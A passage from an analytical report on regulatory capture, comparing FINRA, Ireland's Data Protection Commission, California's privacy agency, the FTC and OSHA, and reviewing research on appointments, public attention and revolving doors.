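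Member firms pay for FINRA through fees, much as thrifts paid for the OTS, but almost any firm that deals in securities with the public has to belong. FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public members than industry ones and divide the elected industry seats among small, medium and large firms. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

Critics think FINRA still favours the firms that pay for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has made this complaint repeatedly, and in 2024 she asked FINRA to explain a fall in enforcement actions (Kahn, 2026, *Demis Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA for AI gains momentum*). Fewer cases could also mean better behaviour, so the fall proves little by itself. More seriously, a 2019 study of brokers' disciplinary records by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record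 of misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs over it, 44 per cent were working in the industry again within a year. FINRA publishes these records so that investors can check them, but it had failed to keep many offenders out of the industry.

FINRA, a private regulator, also missed major frauds. A 2009 review it commissioned found that its examiners had overlooked chances to detect the schemes of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. The SEC, a much older public agency, missed both schemes too, although it received detailed complaints about Madoff from 1992 onwards.

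FINRA's defenders argue that it supplies thousands of expert staff at no cost to taxpayers and examines far more brokerages than the SEC could with its own budget. Some firms complain that it is too strong. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel, and held that the SEC must have a chance to review such an expulsion before it takes effect. Steele (2026), in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

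### Which feature separates the cases?

| Feature | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | OFHEO misses the Freddie Mac scandal at about ten | The OTS was 15 to 19 when it failed over Washington Mutual, and the OCC was over 140 |
| Living on industry fees | OTS, OCC | FINRA lives on fees without a comparable collapse, and the Federal Reserve failed without them |
| Firms free to leave | OTS, OCC, the SEC's voluntary programme | OFHEO's firms could not leave |
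| A few dominant firms | OFHEO, and the OTS with Washington Mutual | Four firms dominate auditing, but inspections still improved audits |

How easily firms could leave a regulator best distinguishes the failures from those that held, especially when the regulator also depended on their fees. The OTS and FINRA both got their funding from the firms they oversaw, but a thrift could switch to another agency and keep much the same business, while a brokerage usually can't. The comparison is imperfect because FINRA mainly polices how brokers treat customers, and a lapse there is less likely to bring down a bank. Some brokers can also leave FINRA by becoming investment advisers, whom the SEC or the states oversee. If being able to leave makes regulators more lenient, FINRA should be more lenient where that move is easy.

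A firm's threat to leave its regulator is more serious when a few firms dominate, as Washington Mutual's share of the OTS's income shows. OFHEO's two firms couldn't leave, so they used their influence in Congress. The large audit firms have had less of both kinds of leverage, because other companies pay for the PCAOB and Congress doesn't set its budget each year. They can now best influence the board through the SEC, which chooses its members, and few people outside the accounting profession notice whom it picks.

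## Have new privacy regulators stood up to technology companies?

A technology company in the European Union can choose its lead privacy regulator by choosing where to put its European headquarters, much as an American savings bank could change its regulator by changing its charter. heise's *Former meta-lobbyist becomes data protection officer* lists Meta, Microsoft, Google and TikTok among the firms that chose Ireland. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) therefore leads EU privacy enforcement against much of the industry. The DPC was slow and often lenient at first in that role but has become stricter. California's privacy agency, which voters created in 2020, has mostly pursued smaller companies, and it gave up much of its boldest rule after businesses and the governor objected. Neither agency's record is clear evidence of capture.

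### An old Irish office with a new job

Ireland has had a data protection office since 1989, but it was tiny for most of its history. It had 27 staff in 2014, according to *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (Bracy, 2026), and it could not impose fines. In 2013 it refused to investigate a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, about Facebook sending users' data to the United States. Two years later the EU's highest court ruled that regulators had to examine such complaints.

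The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, let privacy authorities fine large companies up to 4 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. It also gave each company operating across the EU a lead authority in the country of its main establishment, so that it would not face separate investigations in every member state. Ireland's privacy authority had an entirely new mandate, and under the ten-year definition it counts as a new regulator until 2028.

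The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can make "relevant and reasoned" objections. If it won't amend the draft to meet them, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together and make a binding ruling. The board is stronger than the European networks that Maggetti studied because it can overrule a lenient national authority.

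### What the other regulators changed

The DPC first fined a large technology company under the GDPR in December 2020, and other authorities thought the proposed amount was far too small. Eight of its first ten decisions to fine such companies went to the board. In five of them, the fine rose sharply:

| Decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
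| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, advertising (2022) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, advertising (2022) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Meta, transfers to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

The draft fines in these five cases totalled at most €109 million, and the final fines about €1.8 billion. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page lists €4.04 billion in total fines imposed by April 2026, so roughly two-fifths of that amount resulted from other regulators' objections.

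They disagreed about the law as well as the money. In its draft decisions, the DPC accepted that Meta could treat personalised advertising as part of its contract with users, and so didn't need their consent. The board rejected this and told the DPC to open new investigations into Meta's handling of sensitive data. The DPC went to court, arguing that the board had no power to order a national authority to investigate extra issues. The EU's General Court ruled against it in January 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It looks bad for a regulator to sue to avoid investigating, although the DPC had a serious argument about who decides how an independent authority uses its staff.

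None of the DPC's large technology fines in 2024 and 2025 went to the board. The DPC had probably learned what its peers would accept, which fits the idea that inexperience weakens a new regulator only at first. Repeated public defeats might also have pushed a reluctant regulator to do what its peers wanted.

### Billions in fines and little money

By early 2026 the DPC had imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and its fines totalled almost four times those of second-placed France (RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*). These figures are weaker evidence of strictness than they might seem, because so many of the richest companies have their headquarters in Ireland.

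The speed of the Irish Data Protection Commission's investigations is harder to defend. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million over location data, in an inquiry it had opened in February 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It opened another inquiry, into Google's use of data in advertising, in 2019, and did not expect preliminary conclusions until early 2026 (MLex, *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says*). The French authority fined Google €325 million in 2025, about three years after a complaint. But that was a national case under French rules on cookies and marketing (European Data Protection Board, *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails*), so France didn't need other regulators to agree.

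By September 2026 the DPC had fined companies about €4.5 billion but had collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Most of the money collected came from one €17 million fine on Meta. Under Irish law a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. Niamh Sweeney, one of the DPC's three commissioners, said in spring 2026 that 13 of its 15 completed large investigations were in litigation.

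Appeals can delay other remedies too. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend transfers of European users' data to China unless it complied with the GDPR within six months. In November the Irish High Court paused the orders until it could hear TikTok's appeal. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026)).

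Some of this delay is because the law is new. In December 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect, an Irish court was still hearing arguments about how closely judges should review the DPC's decisions and whether companies could bring new evidence on appeal. The answers will apply to later cases, so future appeals may go faster. The DPC can also change what companies do without collecting a fine. Sweeney pointed out that it had made Instagram and TikTok set the accounts of under-18s to private by default.

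### A former lobbyist as commissioner

The Irish government expanded the DPC from one commissioner to three, and in September 2025 it named Sweeney to the last post. She had spent about six years in public policy jobs at Facebook and WhatsApp, then worked for the payments company Stripe. At the time of her appointment, the DPC was fighting Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, in several courts.

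A five-member panel recommended her after an open competition run by the state's recruitment service. One member was Leo Moore, who leads the technology practice at William Fry, a law firm that has represented multinational and social media companies. The others were a consultant, a senior Justice Department official, the head of the telecoms regulator and a recruitment specialist. Another candidate complained of a conflict of interest, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Lawyer Involved in Selection of Former Facebook Lobbyist* (2025), which summarises reporting by Politico. The complaint is reasonable, but Moore was one of five members, and his firm's client list doesn't show that he favoured anyone.

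More than 40 campaign groups protested in a letter to the EU's justice commissioner. The letter, EDRi's *Concerns Regarding the Independence of the Irish Data Protection Commission* (2025), called Ireland "the bottleneck in the application of the GDPR" and warned that any confidentiality agreement between Sweeney and a regulated company would create a further conflict. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, said the Irish government no longer even pretended to care about enforcing EU law. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the selection process had not protected the DPC's independence.

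The Justice Department replied that it was "fully satisfied" with the process, and the DPC declined to comment (the Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*). The European Commission said it had no power to intervene. The Council for Civil Liberties later said the Commission was asking the government for more information, but admitted it had misread a letter about a different complaint (RTÉ's *ICCL accepts error over letter from European Commission*).

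Sweeney said the commissioners agreed on her first day that she would stay out of decisions on Meta and Stripe, and out of related matters from her years at those companies. She worked at Meta from 2015 to 2021, and it isn't clear from Bracy's report of her explanation whether she could take part in a case about Meta's later conduct. In September 2026 she joined the other two commissioners in fining Google, but she never worked for Google, so the decision is little evidence of how she would treat Meta.

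A former colleague argued in the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset* that her background could help the regulator. Such a person knows how a platform's policy team works and which of its objections are serious. The Irish government evidently doesn't think this background disqualifies someone, since in November 2026 it named Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive, as online safety commissioner. McSweeney had taken Twitter to court and settled in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State's next online safety commissioner* (2026), so we can't assume that everyone who leaves a company stays loyal to it.

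### California starts from nothing

California voters approved a privacy law in November 2020 that created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now also known as CalPrivacy. It was the first American agency devoted entirely to privacy. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who paid for much of the campaign, wanted to make it hard for legislators to weaken the law. The law guarantees the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and lets legislators amend it only in ways that further the law's purpose.

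The governor appoints the chair and one other member of the five-person board. The attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative houses each appoint one. For a year after leaving, members may not work for a business that faced enforcement under the law during their term or the five years before it. But the official who appointed a member can remove that member at any time.

Most of the early appointees came from outside the industry. The first chair, Jennifer Urban, was a law professor at Berkeley, and the first executive director, Ashkan Soltani, had been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission. Tom Kemp, who succeeded Soltani in 2025, was a technology entrepreneur but had also written a book about containing Big Tech.

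The agency still had the usual problems of a body without a predecessor. It had to finish its first rules by July 2022 but took until March 2023. The California Chamber of Commerce used the delay to persuade a judge to postpone enforcement of those rules by a year, but an appeals court reversed the decision in February 2024.

In 2024 it issued its first penalties, small fines on data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information) that had failed to register. In March 2025 it settled its first case under the main privacy law, with Honda, for $632,500. That September it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million. Early in 2026 it fined PlayOn, which sells tickets to school sports events, about $1.1 million, and Ford about $376,000. None of these companies is among the technology giants that the law's campaigners had in mind.

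The agency has had more effect on data brokers. In January 2026 it opened a website where Californians can ask every registered broker to delete their data with a single request. Brokers had to start acting on those requests in August.

### The retreat on automated decisions

The 2020 law required the agency to write rules giving people information about automated decisions and a way to opt out of them. In November 2024 its board voted 4–1 to begin formal work on a broad draft. The draft covered advertising based on people's behaviour and software that only helped a person make an important decision, such as whom to hire.

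Business groups said the rules would cost far too much. In February 2025, 18 state legislators told the agency that it was exceeding its authority, and in April Governor Gavin Newsom warned it about the cost to California's technology industry. In May the board dropped behavioural advertising from the rules and limited them to systems that replace, or substantially replace, human judgment. Agency staff expected the changes to cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt about 90 per cent of the businesses the draft had covered. The board adopted the final rules unanimously in July, and companies must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 2027.

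This meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test than anything the Irish regulator has done. Industry campaigned for a specific change and got most of it. The narrower rule also seems further from the public interest as the ballot measure defined it, because a company can avoid the rule by keeping a person meaningfully involved in the decision.

But this was a single decision, and lobbying may not have settled it. The governor chooses two board members and can remove them at will, so the board had reason to heed his letter whatever companies said. Mactaggart, by then a board member, had cast the only vote against the broad draft because he thought it went beyond privacy. He had fought the industry for years, so he is unlikely to have been captured. Consumer and labour groups opposed the cuts, but they had no comparable allies among the officials who could change the board. The board was most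 likely responding to political pressure that industry encouraged. If the agency also avoids difficult cases against large platforms over the next few years, the argument for capture will be stronger.

### The Federal Trade Commission's longer record

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dates from 1914 and has brought privacy cases since the 1990s. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC relies mostly on its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so it negotiates an order and seeks a penalty if the company breaks it.

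The FTC reached a privacy settlement with Facebook in 2011 that required regular assessments by an outside firm, which Facebook hired and paid. In 2017 that firm, PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. A year later the public learned that the consulting company Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. This is an example of information capture at an agency more than a century old, because the FTC depended on Facebook's contractor to learn whether Facebook was obeying the order.

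In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order, and it paid after a judge approved the settlement the next year. The FTC therefore collected from one company roughly as much as the DPC has imposed on all companies combined. But it got the money by bargaining, and the two dissenting commissioners, including Rohit Chopra, objected that the deal shielded executives and left Facebook's business model alone. A regulator can collect a fine quickly if it offers enough in return, so Ireland's unpaid fines don't necessarily show that the DPC has been softer.

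The FTC was also short of staff. In 2019 it had about 40 people working on privacy and data security for the whole country, while the Irish office had about 110. The FTC began work on general rules for commercial surveillance in 2022 but never completed them.

### Why was Irish enforcement slow and lenient?

A lack of resources is part of the answer. The DPC's staff grew from 196 at the start of 2023 to 295 at the start of 2026, and its funding rose from about €11.7 million in 2018 to €29.1 million in 2025. It asked for €39.8 million for 2026 but got an increase of only about €3 million. It pointed out that the European Commission had 270 people and €55 million for a single law, the Digital Services Act (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025)). But the DPC had underspent its budget in earlier years. A lack of staff can explain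 why an investigation takes six years, but not why the DPC proposed no fine after finishing its investigation of Meta's data transfers.

Legal caution explains those drafts better. Irish judges examine an agency's procedures closely, and the DPC had good reason to expect well-funded appeals. A modest fine on a narrow legal point is easier to defend. Even so, WhatsApp is appealing against a fine of only €5.5 million.

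Ireland's economic interests may also have influenced the DPC. Foreign multinationals pay most of the country's corporation tax, and the Irish government spent years fighting an EU order to collect about €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. Ireland gets jobs and tax revenue from these companies, while most of the people whose data they use live elsewhere. The DPC told ministers that more money would build "confidence in Ireland's regulatory environment". Ministers set its budget, and in 2025 the public expenditure department told it to pause hiring for four to six weeks. None of this shows that ministers asked it to be lenient, and a government that wanted a weak regulator would probably not have doubled the DPC's funding.

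The case for capture rests mainly on technology companies' access to the DPC. noyb has alleged that Facebook developed its legal argument about advertising in private meetings with the DPC before the GDPR took effect, but the DPC denies approving the argument. Such contact is still routine, with multinational technology companies accounting for 498 of the DPC's 1,222 supervisory engagements in 2025. The DPC says these contacts prevent violations, and they may well do so, but they could also lead to information capture. An official who heard Facebook's reasoning often enough could have come to find it natural, and this would be hard to distinguish from an honest legal mistake.

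The companies' lawsuits are some evidence against capture, though the board was responsible for many of the fines they are fighting. LinkedIn, which the DPC fined €310 million in 2024, and TikTok are appealing too. Their appeals are stronger evidence because the DPC proposed those fines itself and no other authority made it raise them. On balance, the early leniency looks more like caution and inexperience, perhaps with some cultural capture, than consistent control by industry.

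The DPC's age explains little, since it was already reluctant to confront Facebook in 2013, when it was more than twenty years old. It became stricter as it gained powers, staff and fellow regulators who could overrule it. The board can't do much about slow investigations, because it has nothing to review until the lead authority produces a draft decision. A new EU regulation addresses this by normally requiring a draft within 15 months in cross-border cases, starting in 2027.

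## Does public attention to appointments protect a regulator?

Ireland's choice of a former Facebook lobbyist as a privacy commissioner drew wide protest, but most appointments to regulators attract far less notice. If an industry gets its way mainly when few people are watching, the attention that surrounds a new agency could protect it until the public loses interest. Researchers have tested parts of this idea. US presidents seem to appoint better-qualified people to the agencies they care about, but there is little evidence that attention limits the influence of politicians or industry.

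### Arguments for and against attention

The best-known case that public attention weakens business influence is *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's study of company takeover rules in Europe and Japan. Few voters take an interest in such rules, so politicians have little reason to master them and tend to defer to company managers, who know the subject well. When a subject angers voters, as executive pay does, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and the managers' expertise counts for less.

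Appointments could work the same way. A president loses little by giving an obscure seat to an industry's favourite candidate. If the post is prominent, journalists will look into the candidate's former clients, and senators will ask about them in public. But the industry's allies also watch prominent posts. Republican senators opposed Elizabeth Warren and Richard Cordray as heads of the CFPB because they knew how much the job mattered.

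Public attention can also lead politicians to interfere with a regulator. Politicians have limited time, and they have most reason to spend it controlling the agencies that matter to them. Hanretty and Koop therefore expected regulators in prominent fields to be less independent of politicians. Whether such interference helps industry depends on what the politicians want.

### Evidence from Western Europe

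To test this, Hanretty and Koop traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 countries. They counted how often an agency got a new head within six months of a change of government, and how long heads usually stayed. They treated frequent changes as a sign of political control.

Hanretty and Koop found that the prominence of an agency's field had no detectable effect on how independent the agency was in practice. Agencies with stronger legal protection, such as long fixed terms and limits on dismissal, were more independent, but the effect was modest. The general strength of the rule of law in a country mattered more than twice as much. An agency's age had no detectable effect, although Hanretty and Koop warned that their data could not properly show how an agency changes as it gets older.

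The result on prominence has two limitations. Hanretty and Koop gave each agency the score of the ministry it was linked to, so a food safety regulator would get the same score during a scandal as in a quiet year. They also measured independence from politicians, not from industry, and the two can be hard to separate. For example, the Portuguese government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus as head of the competition authority after he had argued with ministers over aggressive cases against former state-owned utilities, which had reason to welcome the decision.

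Legal protection may also make politicians more careful to choose an ally in the first place. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, studied about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013. The share of appointees with ties to a governing party rose from 14 per cent in the fifth of the sample with the weakest legal independence to 35 per cent in the fifth with the strongest. The difference remained after allowing for country, agency size and several other factors. Governments were also much more likely to choose a party ally for the top job than for other senior posts.

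The most likely reason ministers make partisan appointments to independent agencies is that they can't give these agencies orders, so they want someone in charge who already agrees with them. But Ennser-Jedenastik notes another possibility, that independent agencies are less visible than ministries and so are convenient places to reward supporters. If so, more public attention might mean fewer partisan appointments.

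Ennser-Jedenastik found no sign that an agency's age affected party appointments in either direction. Politicians might watch a new agency closely because they don't yet know how it will behave, or they might find it easier to appoint an ally to an old agency that the public has forgotten. These findings don't measure capture directly, because party ties aren't industry ties and a party member can be an excellent regulator.

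### Which agencies get the experts?

American evidence more strongly supports the idea that important posts get better people. Hollibaugh, Horton and Lewis (2014), in *Presidents and Patronage*, collected information on the backgrounds of 1,307 people whom President Obama appointed in his first six months. They counted an agency as a priority if it was responsible for an issue he raised in his February 2009 address to Congress.

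In their model, a president weighs the political value of rewarding a campaign worker against the mistakes that person might make. Suppose unforeseen circumstances can push a policy off course by up to R in either direction, with every size of error equally likely. An expert always notices and corrects for this, while the campaign worker notices with probability q. If both share the president's aims, and the harm from an error grows with its square, then in a simplified version of the model the campaign worker gets the job when

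b > s(1 − q)R² / 3.

Here b is the political benefit of the appointment, s is how much the president cares about the agency's work, and R is how much expertise the job needs. An inexpert appointee is worse for the president when s or R is higher.

The appointments broadly fitted this prediction. At priority agencies, the share of appointees with a given qualification, such as a PhD or earlier government experience, was four to eight percentage points higher. The share who had worked on the campaign was about four points lower, a large difference given that the average across agencies was 6 per cent. Agencies that already shared the president's views got more campaign workers and fewer experts, presumably because he had less need to change them.

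Some of these differences passed only a loose statistical test, and they come from a single administration. The study also measured the president's attention, not the public's. And expertise doesn't guarantee independence from industry, since people often learn a subject by working for the firms an agency regulates.

### The Federal Trade Commission, 1914–1929

The early FTC shows how much an agency can change with its members. Newman (2019), in *Personnel is Policy*, argues that whether an industry benefits from an agency depends on who runs it, and that presidents therefore play an important part in capture. Because commissioners keep changing, capture doesn't follow a fixed path. In Newman's account, the big industrial companies known as trusts benefited most from the FTC in 1915–1916 and again in 1925–1929.

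The first of those periods fits poorly with the idea that attention protects a new agency. Control of the trusts had been one of the main issues in the 1912 presidential election, and Congress created the FTC two years later. Yet President Wilson's first appointees included Edward Hurley, a manufacturer who wanted the commission to help business. Wilson also appointed George Rublee, a reformer who had worked on the founding law, but the Senate refused to confirm him. Wilson's later choices were less friendly to large companies, and the commission investigated the biggest meatpackers.

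In 1925 President Coolidge appointed William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, which changed the balance on the commission. It began settling more cases informally and stopped publicising many of them. Culpepper's argument suggests that less publicity would suit business.

*Competition for Antitrust*, a Mercatus Center paper, dates the capture earlier, arguing that the National Civic Federation, a group with strong business ties, ensured that the FTC would serve business from its founding. Both accounts could be partly right, but a favourable law can't explain why the trusts did badly between 1917 and 1924. Newman's account explains the changes better but leaves open whether industry caused them. Coolidge openly favoured business and might have chosen someone like Humphrey without any lobbying, which would make the second period a political reversal.

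### Fear of criticism and length of term

Attention can make a regulator more lenient when only the industry can expose the regulator's mistakes. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, considers an official deciding whether to review an electricity company's prices. A review is worthwhile if the company's costs have fallen, but only the company knows for certain whether they have. The company complains if the official is wrongly tough and stays quiet if the official is wrongly generous, so future employers and colleagues hear about a mistake only when the official was wrongly tough. Officials who doubt their own judgment can protect their reputations by being generous, even though nobody has offered them anything.

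Longer terms should reduce this fear, because life after the job is further away. In Leaver's model, the weight an official gives to reputation, compared with doing the job well, is

δ = 1 / [(1 + i)ᵀ⁺¹ − 1],

where T is the length of the term in years and i is the rate at which the official discounts the future. At an illustrative rate of 5 per cent, moving from a five-year term to a six-year one cuts δ from about 2.9 to 2.5. Capture theories such as Martimort's usually predict more leniency under long terms.

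Leaver compared these predictions using data on 99 electricity companies in 39 American states from 1982 to 1990. An extra year in commissioners' terms raised the chance of a price review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for the companies whose costs had fallen most, and there was no increase for those whose costs had risen most. The yearbooks that supplied the data did not consistently record whether the company or the commission had asked for a review, so some of these reviews may not have been tough decisions.

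Household prices were also lower where terms were longer, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year. Leaver put the saving at roughly $20 a year per household, but that would require a household to use about 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, around three times the typical amount. At typical use, the saving would be about $7.

Voters can push regulators in the opposite direction from firms. In *Oust the Louse*, Hauge, Jamison and Prieger (2011) followed the careers of state utility commissioners from 1970 to 2005. Commissioners who allowed higher electricity prices were more likely to leave before their terms ended and less likely to get another term. Early departures were more common where the governor could remove commissioners without anyone else's approval. After commissioners lost their posts, prices were slightly lower than they would otherwise have been.

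Making officials easy to remove can therefore discourage them from favouring industry, provided those who can remove them want strict regulation. Electricity is a favourable case because customers see the price on every bill. Even there, Hauge and colleagues found that the prices paid by industrial customers, who can organise more easily, affected commissioners' careers more than ordinary retail prices did.

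### Can the revolving door reward strictness?

Public scrutiny of an appointment often focuses on whether the person has worked for the industry or may do so later. The usual fear is that firms reward lenient officials with jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, looked for signs of this in the online CVs of American bank regulators. In a blog post on the study, the economist Cochrane (2014) reports that it covered more than 35,000 current and former regulators, about 10 per cent of whom moved between regulation and industry each year.

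Lucca and colleagues found that more officials left when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, more should have left when it was weak. The researchers suggest that strict enforcement makes banks more eager to hire people who understand the rules, which would give an ambitious official a reason to learn the rules thoroughly and apply them firmly.

This is good evidence against a general trade in favours, but it can't rule out individual deals, such as the leak of PCAOB inspection plans to KPMG. An official who expects to profit from expertise may also prefer complicated rules, whether or not they help the public.

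A new agency that bans its staff from later working in the industry may find it harder to recruit them, and would then depend more on firms for information. According to Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88 per cent of people who became bank regulators in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest.

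### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

For most of the past century, Congress could help a good appointment last by giving commissioners for-cause protection. President Roosevelt dismissed FTC commissioner William Humphrey in 1933 over policy differences, and in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so. That ruling gave for-cause protection its legal basis, and later defenders of regulation relied on it even though Humphrey was a commissioner whom business liked.

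The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the commission exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Under that reasoning, presidents can dismiss the heads of most independent federal agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

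The Federal Reserve kept its protection. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case. But in an earlier order, the Court had distinguished the Fed from other agencies more broadly, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts again treated the Fed as an exception in *Slaughter*.

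The *Slaughter* ruling makes a careful first appointment less valuable, because the appointee may not stay. Suppose a commissioner with a seven-year term takes office in the third year of a one-term president. Under the old rule, the commissioner could expect to serve about two years under that president and five after that president left. Now the next president can remove the commissioner on the first day. An industry that loses the argument over a new agency's first leaders can therefore concentrate on persuading the next president. But the ruling doesn't always favour business, because a new president can also immediately remove an industry ally whom a predecessor appointed.

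Dismissals may attract less scrutiny than appointments. The Senate questions nominees in public before confirming them, but a president can dismiss a commissioner without a hearing and leave the seat empty. The FTC should have five members, with no more than three from one party. After the Supreme Court's ruling it had two, both from the president's party, according to the National Law Review. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* quotes Justice Kagan's 2025 warning that a president with this power could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence".

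A good first leader can still have a lasting effect through the agency's staff and rules. Successors usually have to follow a formal procedure to repeal a rule, and courts can review the repeal. The ruling applies only to federal officials, so it doesn't change the job security of state utility commissioners or of regulators in Europe.

### Does the attention last, and is it only an effect of age?

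Public attention seems to depend more on political conflict and disasters than on an agency's age. Appointments to the CFPB were still causing national arguments fifteen years after it opened, and the attempt to remove Cook from the Federal Reserve was major news when the Fed was more than a century old. A new responsibility can also get little attention at first, as the TSA's work on pipelines did.

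These cases show that attention and age can be separated in principle, but the larger studies haven't separated their effects on capture. Neither of the European studies found that an agency's age affected political control or partisan appointments, and neither measured how much attention a particular appointment received. A better test would compare news coverage of each nomination, from an agency's first head to its latest, with the nominee's ties to industry and later decisions. It would also need to record who was paying attention, since senators, voters and regulated firms can want opposite things from the same appointment.

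## Does a history of conflict with industry protect a regulator?

Public attention can fade within a few years, but an agency's habit of fighting its industry might last longer. The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave the best-known explanation of why some agencies begin as opponents of their industry. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he thought capture theory was misguided, so in the late 1970s he sent students to test it by studying how regulatory agencies set goals and enforced rules. The results appeared in a book he edited in 1980.

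### Who pays and who benefits

Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or are spread over many people. The examples in this table come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a page on Stanford University's website.

| | Concentrated benefits | Dispersed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
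| **Dispersed costs** | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (increases in welfare) |

Stigler's theory describes client politics, in which an industry gains a lot from rules that cost each customer too little to be worth fighting. In entrepreneurial politics, the industry bears the cost and the public benefits, so the industry should normally be able to block the law unless someone arouses the public. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. Pertschuk (1981) recalls in *Stoning the National Nanny* that carmakers had long blamed injuries on "the nut behind the wheel". Nader turned attention to the manufacturer's responsibility for the "second collision", when a passenger's body hits the inside of the car.

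An agency that reformers win in this way should start out hostile to the industry, because its supporters have just spent months describing the industry as a villain and its jobs attract people who agree with them. But Wilson didn't think a hostile start made an agency safe from capture, because the reformers may move on while the industry stays. Bernstein describes a similar change as an agency passes from youth to maturity.

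Conflict with industry can include a fight over the agency's founding law, officials who have spent their careers opposing the industry, and punishment of firms year after year. An agency can have any of these without the others. For example, an agency whose founding law was contested may have officials who spent their careers on the industry's side.

### Workplace and car safety

According to *Strange Bedfellows*, a 1998 law article, reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew Bernstein's work and tried to protect new agencies from the decline he described. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which opened in 1971, was one of these agencies. Many employers disliked it from the start, though it isn't a pure case of entrepreneurial politics because workers had unions to speak for them.

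Some of that hostility came from employers' anger at safety standards that their own industry associations had written for voluntary use. OSHA's founding law required it to adopt these standards. The agency could have phased them in over two years, but it put them all into effect in August 1971 and sometimes enforced them unreasonably, which gave it a lasting reputation as a "nit picker" (U.S. Department of Labor's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973*).

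OSHA was not especially strict, however. A 1974 study by a Senate subcommittee and the GAO found that it inspected only a small percentage of workplaces each year and that inspectors did not cite all the violations they saw. They also spent "an inordinate amount of time" on minor ones, as Remapping Debate's *Caution going to work can be dangerous to your health* reports. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, give the number of large penalties under each administration:

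| Administration | OSHA penalties above $100,000 |
|---|---|
| Nixon and Ford | 0 |
| Carter | 4 |
| Reagan, first term | 0 |
| Reagan, second term | 57, including 14 above $1 million |

Citation counts alone would give a different picture. Federal and state inspectors issued about 324,000 citations in 1976 but only about 150,000 in 1978, during the Carter administration, when OSHA was dropping petty rules and imposing its first very large fines. OSHA imposed far more large fines in its second decade than in its first, under a president who favoured deregulation and had cut its staff, partly because it decided in 1986 to fine the worst offenders separately for each instance of a violation. Even so, the increase in large fines doesn't fit the idea that an agency enforces the law most aggressively just after its founding.

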